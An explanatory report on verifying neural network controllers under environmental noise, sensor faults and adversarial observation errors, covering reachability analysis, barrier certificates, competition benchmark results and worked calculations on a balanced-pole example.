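# Why a safe-or-unsafe verdict is not enough for neural network controllers under noise, sensor faults and attacks

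## The control loop and what a verifier is asked

A neural network controller is a trained deep neural network (DNN) that controls a machine. It takes measurements of the machine's behavior and outputs a command, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, repeatedly while the machine runs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on checking such controllers, lists autonomous vehicles, robot manipulation and power system regulation among their uses. Engineers often train them by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program runs the network in a simulator, scores the results, and adjusts the network's parameters until the scores are high. The trained network has thousands of parameters or more, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the machine will ever collide with something.

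Testing helps, but it can cover only finitely many of the machine's infinitely many possible positions and speeds. Formal verification tries to cover them all by proof. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property the system should have, and returns YES or NO. A NO normally comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. For controllers, the property is very often safety, which means the machine never enters a given set of bad states.

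In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024), Zhi, Wang and colleagues argue that a safe-or-unsafe verdict is not enough for DNN controllers, because noise, unreliable sensors and attackers constantly disturb them. Where a proof of safety fails, they want a verifier to supply proven bounds on the probability of staying safe. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the exact question the verifier is asked, which takes some notation to state.

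### One step of the loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state s is a list of numbers that describes it at a given moment, such as the angle and rotation speed of a pendulum on a motor. At each time step, the controller observes s and computes an action a = π(s), where π is the trained network. The plant then moves to a new state s′ = f(s, a), where f represents the plant's equations of motion, and the loop repeats from s′.

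The plant and controller form a closed loop because the plant's output feeds back into the network. This is the main reason why facts about the network alone do not settle whether the system is safe. A slightly wrong action puts the plant into a slightly different state, and the next action depends on that state, so the error may shrink or grow. An image classifier's error on one photograph, by contrast, does not affect the next. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend stating the requirement for the whole system. Their example, that a vehicle must keep a minimum distance from every other object, does not mention any learned component.

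A trajectory is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the loop passes through from an initial state s₀. The unsafe set contains the states that the plant must never enter, and the horizon is the number of steps that the safety claim covers, which can be infinite. Published definitions vary. For example, *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses a finite horizon, lets the unsafe set change between steps to handle moving obstacles, and adds a goal set for the system to reach. The argument about noise needs only a set of initial states, one fixed unsafe set, and a horizon.

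### Where disturbance enters

So far the loop is undisturbed. Disturbance can enter at two places:

s′ = f(s, a, w)

a = π(s + δ)

The quantity w acts on the plant, so the next state differs from what the action alone would have produced. The quantity δ acts on the observation. When the plant is in state s, the network receives s + δ and computes an action suited to that state, but the action is applied to the plant in state s. Safety depends on the true state, so a reading inside the unsafe set is not a violation if the plant is outside it.

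A crosswind on a bridge is an everyday example of environmental noise. It belongs in w because it pushes the car sideways regardless of the steering. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a low-cost underwater vehicle has to follow a pipe or cable through ocean currents.

Mud on a parking sensor can make the reported distance wrong without changing the car's actual position, so the error belongs in δ. Sensor noise is a random error that varies from reading to reading, whereas a sensor fault lasts, with readings that stick at one value, carry a constant bias or stop arriving. Farrell and colleagues include a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS and the drone may lose its signal. A lost signal fits the formula badly because there is no reading to add δ to.

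An attacker might feed false vehicle counts to a controller that uses them to set a traffic light's green phases. The error in the counts is again δ, but the attacker chooses its value at each step and will choose the most damaging one available. Analysts therefore assume an attack budget, the largest change the attacker can make to an observation.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) uses a single disturbance term for modelling errors, external perturbations, sensor noise and actuator faults, rather than separating w and δ. This is mathematically valid, since one can always merge f and π into one function of the state and all the disturbances. This report keeps two symbols because w, such as a gust of wind, acts on the plant directly, while δ passes through the network first, so its effect depends on how sharply the network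 responds to a small change in its input.

One can describe the values that w and δ may take with either a set or a probability distribution. A set, such as the "admissible perturbations" in *Closing the Loop*, contains every disturbance that may happen. A distribution also specifies how often each one happens. A set is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about safety, but computing a probability of safety requires a distribution, or at least samples from one, and therefore more knowledge of the disturbance.

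### Three questions about safety

Zhi and colleagues work with the observation error only. Their f contains no w, and at each step they draw δ from one fixed distribution μ. They also assume that f and π are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. About this loop they ask three things:

1. Is the system almost-surely safe, that is, does it avoid the unsafe set for ever with probability one, from every initial state?
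2. What is the probability that it stays safe for ever?
3. What is the probability that it stays safe for T steps?

Qualitative verification seeks a yes to question 1. Quantitative verification answers the other two questions with a lower and an upper bound, and the true probability provably lies between them for every initial state.

The almost-sure question is qualitative, but it already includes noise. A yes means the loop is safe with the disturbance switched on. A qualitative verifier may not reach an answer, though. Seshia and colleagues point out that the general problem is undecidable for systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Practical tools stop without an answer after a while, and Zhi and colleagues record this as "Unknown". A loop that is safe but hard to prove safe gets the same result as one that crashes on every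 tenth run.

A lower bound of 0.95 on the probability that the system stays safe is a guarantee that an engineer can weigh against a requirement. An upper bound of 0.60 proves that the probability is no higher than 0.60, so no better analysis could show this controller to be safer than that. A lower bound of zero holds for any system, even a perfectly safe one, so on its own it shows only that the method produced no higher bound. Zhi and colleagues treat it as indicating that the system does reach the unsafe set at some finite time, which does not follow.

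The probability of staying safe depends on the horizon. Suppose that at every step a machine has a one in a thousand chance of entering the unsafe set, whatever happened before. It stays safe for 100 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, and for 1,000 steps with probability about 0.37. The probability that it stays safe forever is zero, the same as for a machine that fails within a minute. The verifier is therefore also asked about safety over T steps, which can distinguish the two machines.

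### Where the claim comes from

In an April 2024 technical report, released ahead of the computer-aided verification conference CAV 2024, Zhi and colleagues write that qualitative results "fall short for DNN-controlled systems" because of uncertainties such as environment noises, unreliable sensors and malicious attacks. Their abstract more bluntly calls qualitative verification "inadequate". Their procedure is less dismissive. It first tries to prove almost-sure safety by searching for a barrier certificate (a function of the state that serves as a proof once certain properties are checked), and computes probabilities only if that search fails. They therefore treat a qualitative proof of safety as worth having, but continue the analysis when they can't find one.

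Some of the same researchers had made a similar point a few months earlier. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the same model of a perturbed observation and criticize earlier verification work as mainly qualitative and lacking quantitative guarantees. They study the reward a controller collects rather than its safety, and they criticize only a gap in the literature. The 2024 paper added the stronger claim that qualitative results fall short because of noise, sensor faults and attacks.

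That statement lists environmental noise first, but the model behind it has no term for a disturbance of the plant, and a footnote in the 2023 paper leaves probabilistic dynamics to future work. For environment noises, the 2024 paper cites a 2020 article by Zhang and colleagues whose title refers to adversarial perturbations of state observations. The model therefore represents all three sources by δ. The claim may still hold for wind or friction, but the paper's theorems are about wrong observations.

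Zhi and colleagues cite the 2022 journal version of the article by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry to support their claims that most existing verification is qualitative and that quantitative engines are needed. The article supports both claims. Seshia and colleagues had already asked, in the October 2017 revision, for verifiers whose output is "not just YES/NO but a numeric value". However, their reasons differ from those of Zhi and colleagues. Seshia and colleagues mention that other drivers and pedestrians may need probabilistic models, and that requirements can themselves be quantitative, such as a required level of performance. The numeric value could therefore be a safety margin or a cost as easily as a probability.

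Verifiers traditionally let the environment do anything within stated limits, erring on the side of including too much. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect such a model to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. Uncertainty could therefore make a yes-or-no answer uninformative, because the limits have to be wide and something can always go wrong within wide limits. How often that happens has to be calculated for each controller and disturbance.

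### A loop small enough to work by hand

Take a plant whose state is a single number x, with the dynamics

x′ = 2x + u + w

where u is the controller's action. One can picture x as the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart, in units that put the point of no return at 1 on either side. The unsafe set is then |x| ≥ 1, and the pole starts upright, at x = 0. Left alone, the plant is unstable. With u and w both zero, a tilt of 0.1 doubles to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.6, and the plant is in the unsafe set after four steps.

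The controller pushes against the tilt it observes:

u = −1.5(x + δ)

This is a straight line, and it may seem a poor stand-in for a neural network. But a very small network computes it exactly. The standard building block is the ReLU unit, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Write z for the observation x + δ. Then z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), and so

u = −1.5 ReLU(z) + 1.5 ReLU(−z)

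which is a network with one hidden layer of two units. For z = 0.4 the first unit returns 0.4 and the second 0, giving u = −0.6; for z = −0.4 they swap roles and u = 0.6. Real controllers have many more units and bend in many places, and most of the labour of verifying them comes from the bends. Here they cancel, which leaves only the effects of the disturbance to look at.

Putting the controller into the plant gives x′ = 2x − 1.5x − 1.5δ + w, or

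x′ = 0.5x − 1.5δ + w

A single step from x = 0.4 shows the effect of each entry point. Without disturbance or observation error, the next state is 0.2. A disturbance of w = 0.1 on the plant makes it 0.3. An observation error of δ = 0.1 makes the controller push too hard, and the next state is 0.05. None of the three questions can be answered for this loop until someone specifies how large w and δ can become and whether they have a distribution.

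## How a yes-or-no verdict is computed

Suppose the pole from the worked example stands in a draught that can change its tilt by at most 0.49 per step in either direction, and that the sensor is perfect. Then w lies in [−0.49, 0.49], δ is zero, and the loop is x′ = 0.5x + w. A verifier checks whether the tilt can ever reach 1. Most verifiers use one of two methods. Reachability analysis computes which states are possible at each step. A barrier certificate proves that the state can never cross a certain boundary.

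### Following a set of states forward

Reachability analysis starts from the set of initial states and follows the whole set at once. At each time step, the verifier

1. computes a set that contains every action the network could output for the current states;
2. computes a set that contains every state the plant could move to under those actions and any allowed disturbance;
3. tests whether the new states overlap the unsafe set;
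4. repeats the procedure from the new states.

If there is no overlap at any step up to the horizon, the system is safe for that horizon.

For the pole, we can do this exactly. If the tilt lies somewhere in [−R, R], the next tilt lies in an interval of radius 0.5R + 0.49, and every value in that interval can occur. Starting from R = 0, the radius grows to 0.49, 0.735, 0.8575 and 0.919. After t steps it is 0.98(1 − 0.5ᵗ), which approaches but never exceeds 0.98, so the pole cannot fall.

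The calculation is this easy only because the loop is linear. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes finding the smallest interval enclosure of a nonlinear function as generally intractable. Verifiers therefore compute a larger enclosure. It can be too large but not too small, because an enclosure that left out even one reachable state could not prove safety.

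The enclosure that is fastest to compute keeps only a lower and an upper limit for every quantity. In the pole's controller, when x lies in [−R, R], each of the two ReLU units outputs something in [0, R], so the action u lies in [−1.5R, 1.5R], which is its exact range. In the plant, 2x lies in [−2R, 2R], so adding the ranges of 2x, u and w gives a radius of 3.5R + 0.49 for the next tilt. The radius is 0.49 after one step and 2.205 after two, far past the point of no return. The verifier cannot prove the system safe for even two steps, although the true tilt by then is at most 0.735.

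Each range was correct, but adding them overstated the combined range. The largest value of 2x occurs at x = R and the largest value of u at x = −R, and the pole cannot be in both places at once. Adding the ranges ignores the fact that the controller always pushes against the tilt. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) compares this separate treatment with one that combines the plant and controller before computing a range. For the pole, combining them first gives a factor of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while treating them separately gives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

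### Tighter enclosures and what they cost

To combine plant and controller, the verifier needs a description of the network that still contains x. Many current tools use linear bounds, which trap the network's output between two straight-line functions of its input. On [−R, R], the graph of a ReLU unit lies below the straight line from (−R, 0) to (R, R) and above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. If one uses a slope of one half for the lower lines, the pole's controller satisfies

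−1.5x − 0.75R ≤ u ≤ −1.5x + 0.75R

Now most of the 2x in the plant cancels, and the next radius is 1.25R + 0.49. At the second step it is 1.10, half of what plain intervals gave but still too large. Tools can also tune the slopes, as *Closing the Loop* explains. The best slope here is five sixths, which lowers the next radius to 0.75R + 0.49. The bound still exceeds 1, but one step later.

The remaining error comes from the bend at zero. The verifier can remove it by splitting [−R, R] into [−R, 0] and [0, R] and bounding each half separately. Within each half, both ReLU units are straight lines, so the linear bounds are exact. Combining the two results gives the true radius, 0.5R + 0.49, and therefore a proof over any finite horizon. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, splits the regions where they are inconclusive, and repeats the process on the pieces.

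The pole's controller needs one split because both its units bend at the same place. In a larger network, n units that could each be on or off over the region allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, so a verifier splits only where the bounds require it. Graphics processors help a good deal because, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, one can process tens of thousands of pieces at once.

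In systems with several state variables, enclosing the possible states in a box can add further error. For example, a loop might rotate a two-number state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step and shrink it by a tenth. After one step, an upright square of initial states stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is about 1.27 times as wide as the original square. If the verifier continues from that box, the box grows by the same factor at every step. After ten steps it is about 11 times as wide as the original square, while the true set has shrunk to about a third of its original width. Specialists call this the wrapping effect. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) identifies it as the cause of the rapidly compounding errors that often arose when researchers simply chained an analysis of the network to an analysis of the plant.

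One remedy is to treat several steps as a single function. Two steps of the turning loop rotate the square by 90 degrees, so an upright box fits it exactly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls reachability analysis "concrete" when it goes one step at a time and "symbolic" when it covers several steps together. Symbolic analysis is more accurate, but it needs a copy of the network for each step, so the problem grows with the number of steps. CLIPPER, the algorithm in *Closing the Loop*, works on a single graph of all the steps and can split either the network's units or the enclosures of the plant's equations.

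### Unsafe, or merely not proven

When an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the system may be able to reach an unsafe state, or the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system can never reach. The overlap alone does not show which is true, so α,β-CROWN returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

To falsify a safety claim, a tool needs a counterexample, which it usually looks for by simulating runs from random points or from the corners of the initial set. A simulated run is not quite a proof, because the computer rounds numbers and approximates the plant's differential equations. According to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the tool CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, which also encloses the numerical error. If none does, CORA tries to prove safety.

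If the draught on the pole could reach 0.51, a constant push of that size in one direction would bring the tilt to 1.004 at the sixth step, and this one violating run is enough for a "no". Random simulation would seldom find such a run, because the push has to stay close to its maximum for several steps in a row. If the draught could reach only 0.49, no violating run would exist. A tool that used only plain intervals would then have neither a proof nor a counterexample, and would return "unknown" for a safe loop however many runs it simulated.

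### Barrier certificates

Reachability analysis over T steps does not show whether the system is safe after step T. For the pole, a state in the interval [−0.98, 0.98] is still in it at the next step, since 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.49 = 0.98. The interval is therefore a robust invariant set, which means that no disturbance within the assumed limits can force the state out of it. The pole starts inside the interval and the unsafe set lies outside it, so the pole is safe at every step.

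In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to a car on a single-lane road with another car ahead or behind. They proved that any controller obeying certain limits on its actions avoids collisions for a trip of any length, even if its reaction time and braking force vary within bounds. They then checked two trained networks against those limits and found many counterexamples.

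A barrier certificate describes an invariant set by means of a function B that assigns a number to every state. In the discrete-time form that Zhi and colleagues use, B has to satisfy three conditions for some constant λ with 0 < λ ≤ 1:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s;
2. B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
3. B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ)B(s) for every state s, where s′ is the next state.

Since 1 − λ is never negative, the third condition ensures that if B is zero or less now, it is also zero or less at the next step. B starts at zero or less by the first condition, so it stays there, and by the second condition the system never enters the unsafe set. This holds for any number of steps and doesn't require computing any trajectories.

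To include disturbance, Zhi and colleagues require the third condition for every state s and every observation error δ that can occur:

B(f(s, π(s + δ))) ≤ (1 − λ)B(s)

The verdict depends on the distribution μ of δ only through the range of values μ can produce, so an error that occurs once in a million steps counts as much as one that occurs every second step. The same reasoning applies to a disturbance w of the plant, where w enters f and the condition must hold for every allowed w.

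For the pole, B(x) = |x| − 0.98 with λ = 0.5 passes all three conditions. At the initial state, B(0) = −0.98, which is below zero. In the unsafe set |x| is at least 1, so B is at least 0.02. For the third condition, the next tilt is 0.5x + w and |w| is at most 0.49, so

B(x′) = |0.5x + w| − 0.98 ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.49 − 0.98 = 0.5(|x| − 0.98) = 0.5B(x)

This short calculation replaces the whole sequence of sets. With the same λ, any function |x| − c with 0.98 ≤ c < 1 also satisfies the conditions for a certificate. A numerical search for c would have to find a value in this interval, which is only 0.02 wide and gets narrower as the disturbance approaches the largest that the loop can withstand.

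### Certificates that are neural networks

Nobody can guess a certificate for a plant with a dozen state variables and a trained controller. A common approach has been to assume B is a polynomial and solve for its coefficients, but Zhi and colleagues point out that a valid certificate need not be a polynomial. Many researchers now train a second neural network to serve as B and call it a neural barrier certificate.

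The training uses a finite grid of sample states. At each one, a program measures how much the candidate violates the conditions, for example how far B rises above zero at an initial state, and adjusts the candidate to reduce the total. Meeting the conditions on the grid doesn't prove that they hold between its points, so a verifier checks the candidate over the whole state space. Any state where a condition fails is a counterexample and goes into the training data. Zhi and colleagues also make the grid finer before they train again. This cycle, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, ends when a candidate passes or the time runs out.

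Suppose training produced the candidate B(x) = |x| − 0.9 for the pole. The verifier would reject it and could return x = 0.9 and w = 0.49 as a counterexample, because B is 0 at that tilt and 0.04 one step later. The counterexample rules out this candidate, but the controller is still safe, so a neural certificate can fail its check even when the system is safe.

The check also takes the most computation. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, call it the primary computational bottleneck for a related kind of certificate. Many teams run the check with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or proves that none exist. These solvers become much slower as the certificate grows. Vertovec and colleagues replace the exact conditions with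 linear bounds that are stricter and easier to check, and subdivide the state space where the bounds are too loose. This lets them verify larger networks, but a valid certificate can fail the stricter test.

Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, make that complaint about earlier checks for certificates built from ReLU units, and add that none of those checks could show a certificate to be wrong. Their own test, for continuous-time plants, can verify a certificate or show it to be wrong. The boundary where a ReLU network equals zero consists of flat pieces, and the set inside is invariant exactly when the plant's motion never points outwards on any piece. The test finds all the pieces and checks each one.

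An "Unknown" from a certificate search can therefore mean that the system is unsafe, that the training missed a certificate that exists, or that the checker rejected a valid one. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states, for a slightly different set of conditions, that a system is safe under every allowed disturbance if and only if a certificate exists. So if the search fails on a system that is safe in this sense, a certificate exists but the search did not find or confirm it. However, the theorem guarantees only that some function is a valid certificate, and a network of the chosen size may be unable to represent that function.

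A k-inductive certificate can be easier to find because it relaxes the ordinary third condition. B must be zero or less at the next step only when it has been zero or less for k steps in a row. B must also be zero or less for the first k states of every run. In the turning loop, for example, suppose B is negative inside an upright square and positive outside. A state near a corner of the square turns to a point outside it, so B fails as an ordinary certificate. After two steps, however, the square has shrunk and its sides are again parallel to the original ones, so if two successive states are inside, the third is as well. The square is therefore a valid 2-inductive certificate for any initial set that stays inside it for the first two states. A circle would have worked as an ordinary certificate, but a search does not always find one.

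*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Lavaei, 2026) uses a variant in which B may rise up to k − 1 times, by at most a fixed amount each time. The drawback of both versions is that the verifier must analyze k steps of the loop together, including k separate disturbances.

Zhi and colleagues report two cases in which the relaxation changed the answer. One was a cart balancing a pole, with observation errors of up to 0.01. The other was Tora, in which a rotating weight has to steady a cart on a spring, with errors of up to 0.02. The search for an ordinary certificate timed out on both, so the answer was "Unknown", although no simulated run of either system failed. With 2-inductive certificates, they proved both systems safe without using probability.

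### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, keeps a public record of how reachability tools perform on neural network controllers. In the 2026 edition, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, using the same hardware for all. Each benchmark consists of a plant, one or more trained controllers, a set of initial states and a requirement. In one, a car has to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake, and all four tools proved that it does. Some requirements are about safety and others about reaching a goal in time. Several benchmarks come in more than one version, and the tools did not all attempt the same ones. The result tables in the report add up as follows:

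| Tool | Verified | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The totals are not scores, and the organisers say they do not aim to rank the results. One of immrax's two violations is doubtful. It is for the benchmark on the attitude of a rotating body, which immrax verified according to the accompanying text.

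Few of the answers are "unknown", and some of those depend on the tool. CORA could not decide whether one controller for a double pendulum meets its requirement. CROWN-Reach proved in 67 seconds that it does, after dividing the initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it in about 14 minutes with 72 pieces. JuliaReach failed on a quadrotor controller that CORA verified in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in almost an hour. Both controllers meet their requirements, so each "unknown" came from the limits of one tool's enclosures.

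No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target. The simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after halving the range of initial velocities. Another hard case is a pole on a cart whose controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA reports it as verified, but only for an initial set reduced to 40 percent of its width in each of four dimensions, which is under 3 percent of the original volume.

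Violations were often easy to find. JuliaReach started the airplane benchmark from the highest value in every dimension and found a violation within seven control steps. The double pendulum benchmark has two controllers, labelled "less robust" and "more robust". The less robust one passed, but three tools proved that the more robust one violates its requirement. The more robust controller had to stay within tighter limits, so the two verdicts are not comparable.

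Verdicts also depend on details of the model. In the benchmarks as designed, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action in between, but the tool immrax models it as reacting continuously. Under this assumption, the single-pendulum benchmark violates its requirement, whereas the other three tools verified it using the fixed intervals.

How a controller was trained can matter as much as which tool verifies it. For a robot that must drive around an obstacle, the organisers supplied one controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

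All of these systems are small. Sasaki and colleagues report at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 6 outputs, and note that tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation. The difficulty is that the analysis must pass repeatedly through both network and plant. Progress has mostly been in speed. The verdicts hardly changed from the previous year's edition, described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), but JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

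Only one of the 12 benchmarks has a disturbance term in its equations. It is a simple car model known as the unicycle, where an error of at most 0.0001 acts on the acceleration. JuliaReach models this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that varies during the run. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after each instruction, but the tools fixed that choice in advance, either always taking the middle value or always taking the one that brings the aircraft closer together. None of the 12 benchmarks includes any error in what the controller observes.

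Every benchmark allows for uncertainty about the initial state, but that uncertainty enters only once, whereas w and δ enter at every step. Zhi and colleagues remark that earlier reachability tools do not consider perturbations, and the competition largely supports this. The method can include perturbations, however. The definition of a safe system in *Closing the Loop* allows a new disturbance from a bounded set at every step, as the calculation for the pole did.

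## Environmental noise and what the verdict leaves out

Environmental noise is the simplest disturbance to analyse, because the controller still observes the true state. For the pole, δ is zero and only the draught w varies:

x′ = 0.5x + w

How much a safe-or-unsafe verdict leaves out depends first on whether this noise has a limit.

### Noise without a limit

Engineers often model noise with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, in which large values are rare but none is impossible. Suppose every draught is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. At every step, whatever the tilt, there is a positive probability of a draught large enough to push it past 1. No controller can prevent this, since the draught acts after the controller has chosen its action. So no controller is almost-surely safe for any σ above zero.

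That answer is the same for σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, but the risk of a fall is very different. With σ = 0.5, a draught of 1 or more in either direction has probability 0.0455, and an existing tilt only makes a fall more likely, so the pole falls with probability at least 0.0455 at each step. At ten steps a second, the probability that it falls within ten seconds is over 99 percent. With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the tilt never exceeds about 0.115, so the point of no return is more than eight standard deviations away. The probability of a fall within an hour is below 2 × 10⁻¹³.

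A few loops are exceptions to this rule. If the effect of the draught were proportional to the tilt, as in x′ = 0.5x + xw, a perfectly upright pole would stay upright however strong the draught was. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, characterised such exceptions without assuming any limit on the noise. They call a set of states absorbing if a system that enters it stays there with probability one. For a closed and bounded safe set, and under a mild continuity condition, they proved that the probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every state exactly when the safe set has no non-empty absorbing subset.

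In that case, the probability of surviving also shrinks at least geometrically. For some number of steps m, the probability of surviving m steps is at most ρ from every starting state, where ρ is below one. The probability of surviving n steps is then at most ρ to the power n/m, with the exponent rounded down. For the pole with σ = 0.5, m is 1 and ρ is 0.9545, so the probability of surviving 100 steps is at most 0.9545¹⁰⁰, or just under 1 percent.

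Every real draught has a limit. One could object that the verdict is uninformative only because of the bell curve's tails, and that a model with a realistic limit would give a more informative one.

### Noise with a limit

Suppose each draught is drawn independently and uniformly from between −r and r. If r is 0.5 or less, the pole never falls, because a tilt smaller than 1 is halved and then grows by at most 0.5, which leaves it smaller than 1. If r is larger than 0.5, a long enough run of pushes close to r in one direction takes the tilt towards 2r, which is past the point of no return. The correct verdict changes from safe to unsafe once r exceeds 0.5. Zhi and colleagues say they turned to probabilities because almost-sure safety does not always hold as perturbations increase.

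The probability of a fall does not jump in the same way. The table gives this probability for a one-hour run (36,000 steps) that starts with the pole upright.

| Largest draught r | Correct verdict | Probability of a fall within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | safe | 0 |
| 0.501 | unsafe | below 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.51 | unsafe | between 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.60 | unsafe | above 0.94 |

One short calculation gives all the figures for the unsafe cases. Take r = 0.51. Each step halves the effect of all earlier draughts, so the tilt is

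x = w₀ + w₁/2 + w₂/4 + w₃/8 + …

where w₀ is the latest draught, w₁ the one before it, and so on back to the start. If every draught were 0.51, the tilt would approach 1.02. A fall to that side therefore needs a long run of draughts that are all close to the maximum.

To measure how close, let eₖ = 1 − wₖ/0.51 be the shortfall of each draught. It is 0 for a push of full strength towards the fall and 2 for a push of full strength the other way. Substituting this into the sum shows that x ≥ 1 requires

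e₀ + e₁/2 + e₂/4 + … ≤ η, with η = 2 − 1/0.51 ≈ 0.0392

No shortfall is negative, so the first six terms alone add up to at most η. The combinations of six shortfalls that meet this condition form a six-dimensional pyramid in one corner of the cube of all combinations. Its edges along the axes have lengths η, 2η, 4η, 8η, 16η and 32η. Its volume is the product of these lengths divided by 6!, which is η⁶ · 2¹⁵ / 6!.

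Each shortfall has a uniform distribution between 0 and 2, so the whole cube has volume 2⁶, and the probability of landing in the pyramid is the ratio of the two volumes. The pole can fall to either side, which doubles the result:

P(|x| ≥ 1) ≤ 2 · η⁶ · 2¹⁵ / (2⁶ · 6!) ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻⁹

This holds at every step from the sixth onwards, and before the sixth step a fall is impossible. The probability of a fall at some point during the hour is at most 36,000 times as large, or about 0.019 percent.

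A similar calculation gives a lower limit on the risk. If the pole is upright or leaning to the right, seven draughts to the right will knock it over when their shortfalls, added up with the same weights, come to at most 0.0236. This has probability 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, and by symmetry the same is true for a pole leaning to the left. The risk is therefore at least this high in every stretch of seven steps, whatever happened before, and at least 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ over an hour. This means that a pole in a draught of up to 0.51 eventually falls with probability one, although the average wait is somewhere between 110 days and 1,700 years of continuous running.

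For r = 0.501, η is about 0.004, and the upper bound drops to the figure in the table. For r = 0.6, four strong draughts in a row are enough to make the pole fall. The probability of a fall in each stretch of four steps is at least 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the pole has less than a 6 percent chance of surviving the 9,000 such stretches in an hour. Limiting the noise makes the verdict informative at r = 0.5, but above that value the verdict is "unsafe" both for a pole that will almost certainly stand for the hour and for one that will almost certainly fall.

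### What a verdict omits

The difference grows even larger over time. The earlier machine has a one in a thousand chance of failing at each step, and a second machine has a chance of 10⁻⁹. Neither is almost-surely safe. At ten steps a second, their probabilities of having failed are as follows.

| Running time | 10⁻⁹ per step | 10⁻³ per step |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 0.000001 percent | 1 percent |
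| One minute | 0.00006 percent | 45 percent |
| One hour | 0.0036 percent | practically 100 percent |
| One year | 27 percent | practically 100 percent |

The machine with the higher rate gets through the hour with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Whether the other machine's risk is acceptable depends on how long it has to run, which is minutes for a missile's guidance system and years for a ventilation controller.

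A correct "unsafe" verdict thus omits

- how probable a failure is;
- how that probability grows with running time;
- whether the disturbances that cause a failure are common or extremely rare;
- how much the risk depends on the state in which the system starts;
- which of two unsafe controllers is the better one.

The last omission matters when an engineer has to choose between two unsafe controllers. Suppose a gentler controller, u = −1.2x, replaces the pole's controller while the draught stays within 0.51. The loop is then x′ = 0.8x + w. A constant push of 0.51 would take the tilt towards 2.55, so this controller is unsafe too. Three successive draughts of at least 0.41 in the direction of the tilt are now enough to make the pole fall, which has a probability of a little under one in a thousand. An hour has 12,000 stretches of three steps, so the probability that the pole stays up for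 the hour is less than 2 in 100,000. With the original controller in the same draught, that probability is over 99.98 percent.

One can still rank these two controllers with a yes-or-no verifier by running it for a range of draughts and noting where the verdict changes. The original controller tolerates draughts of up to 0.5, and the gentler one tolerates draughts of up to 0.2. This ranking is correct and requires no assumption about how often each draught occurs. But the two limits don't show that, in a draught of 0.51, one pole will probably stand for months and the other will fall within the hour.

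### When safety for ever is possible at all

For an upright pole, the probability of never falling is one when r is at most 0.5 and zero when r is larger. There is no draught for which it is, say, 60 percent. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, proved a general theorem that explains this. They consider systems of the form x′ = f(x, d), where d is the disturbance, and assume that

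1. f is continuous, so that small changes in the state or the disturbance have small effects on the next state;
2. the safe set is compact, which here means closed and bounded;
3. the disturbance at each step is an independent draw from one fixed distribution;
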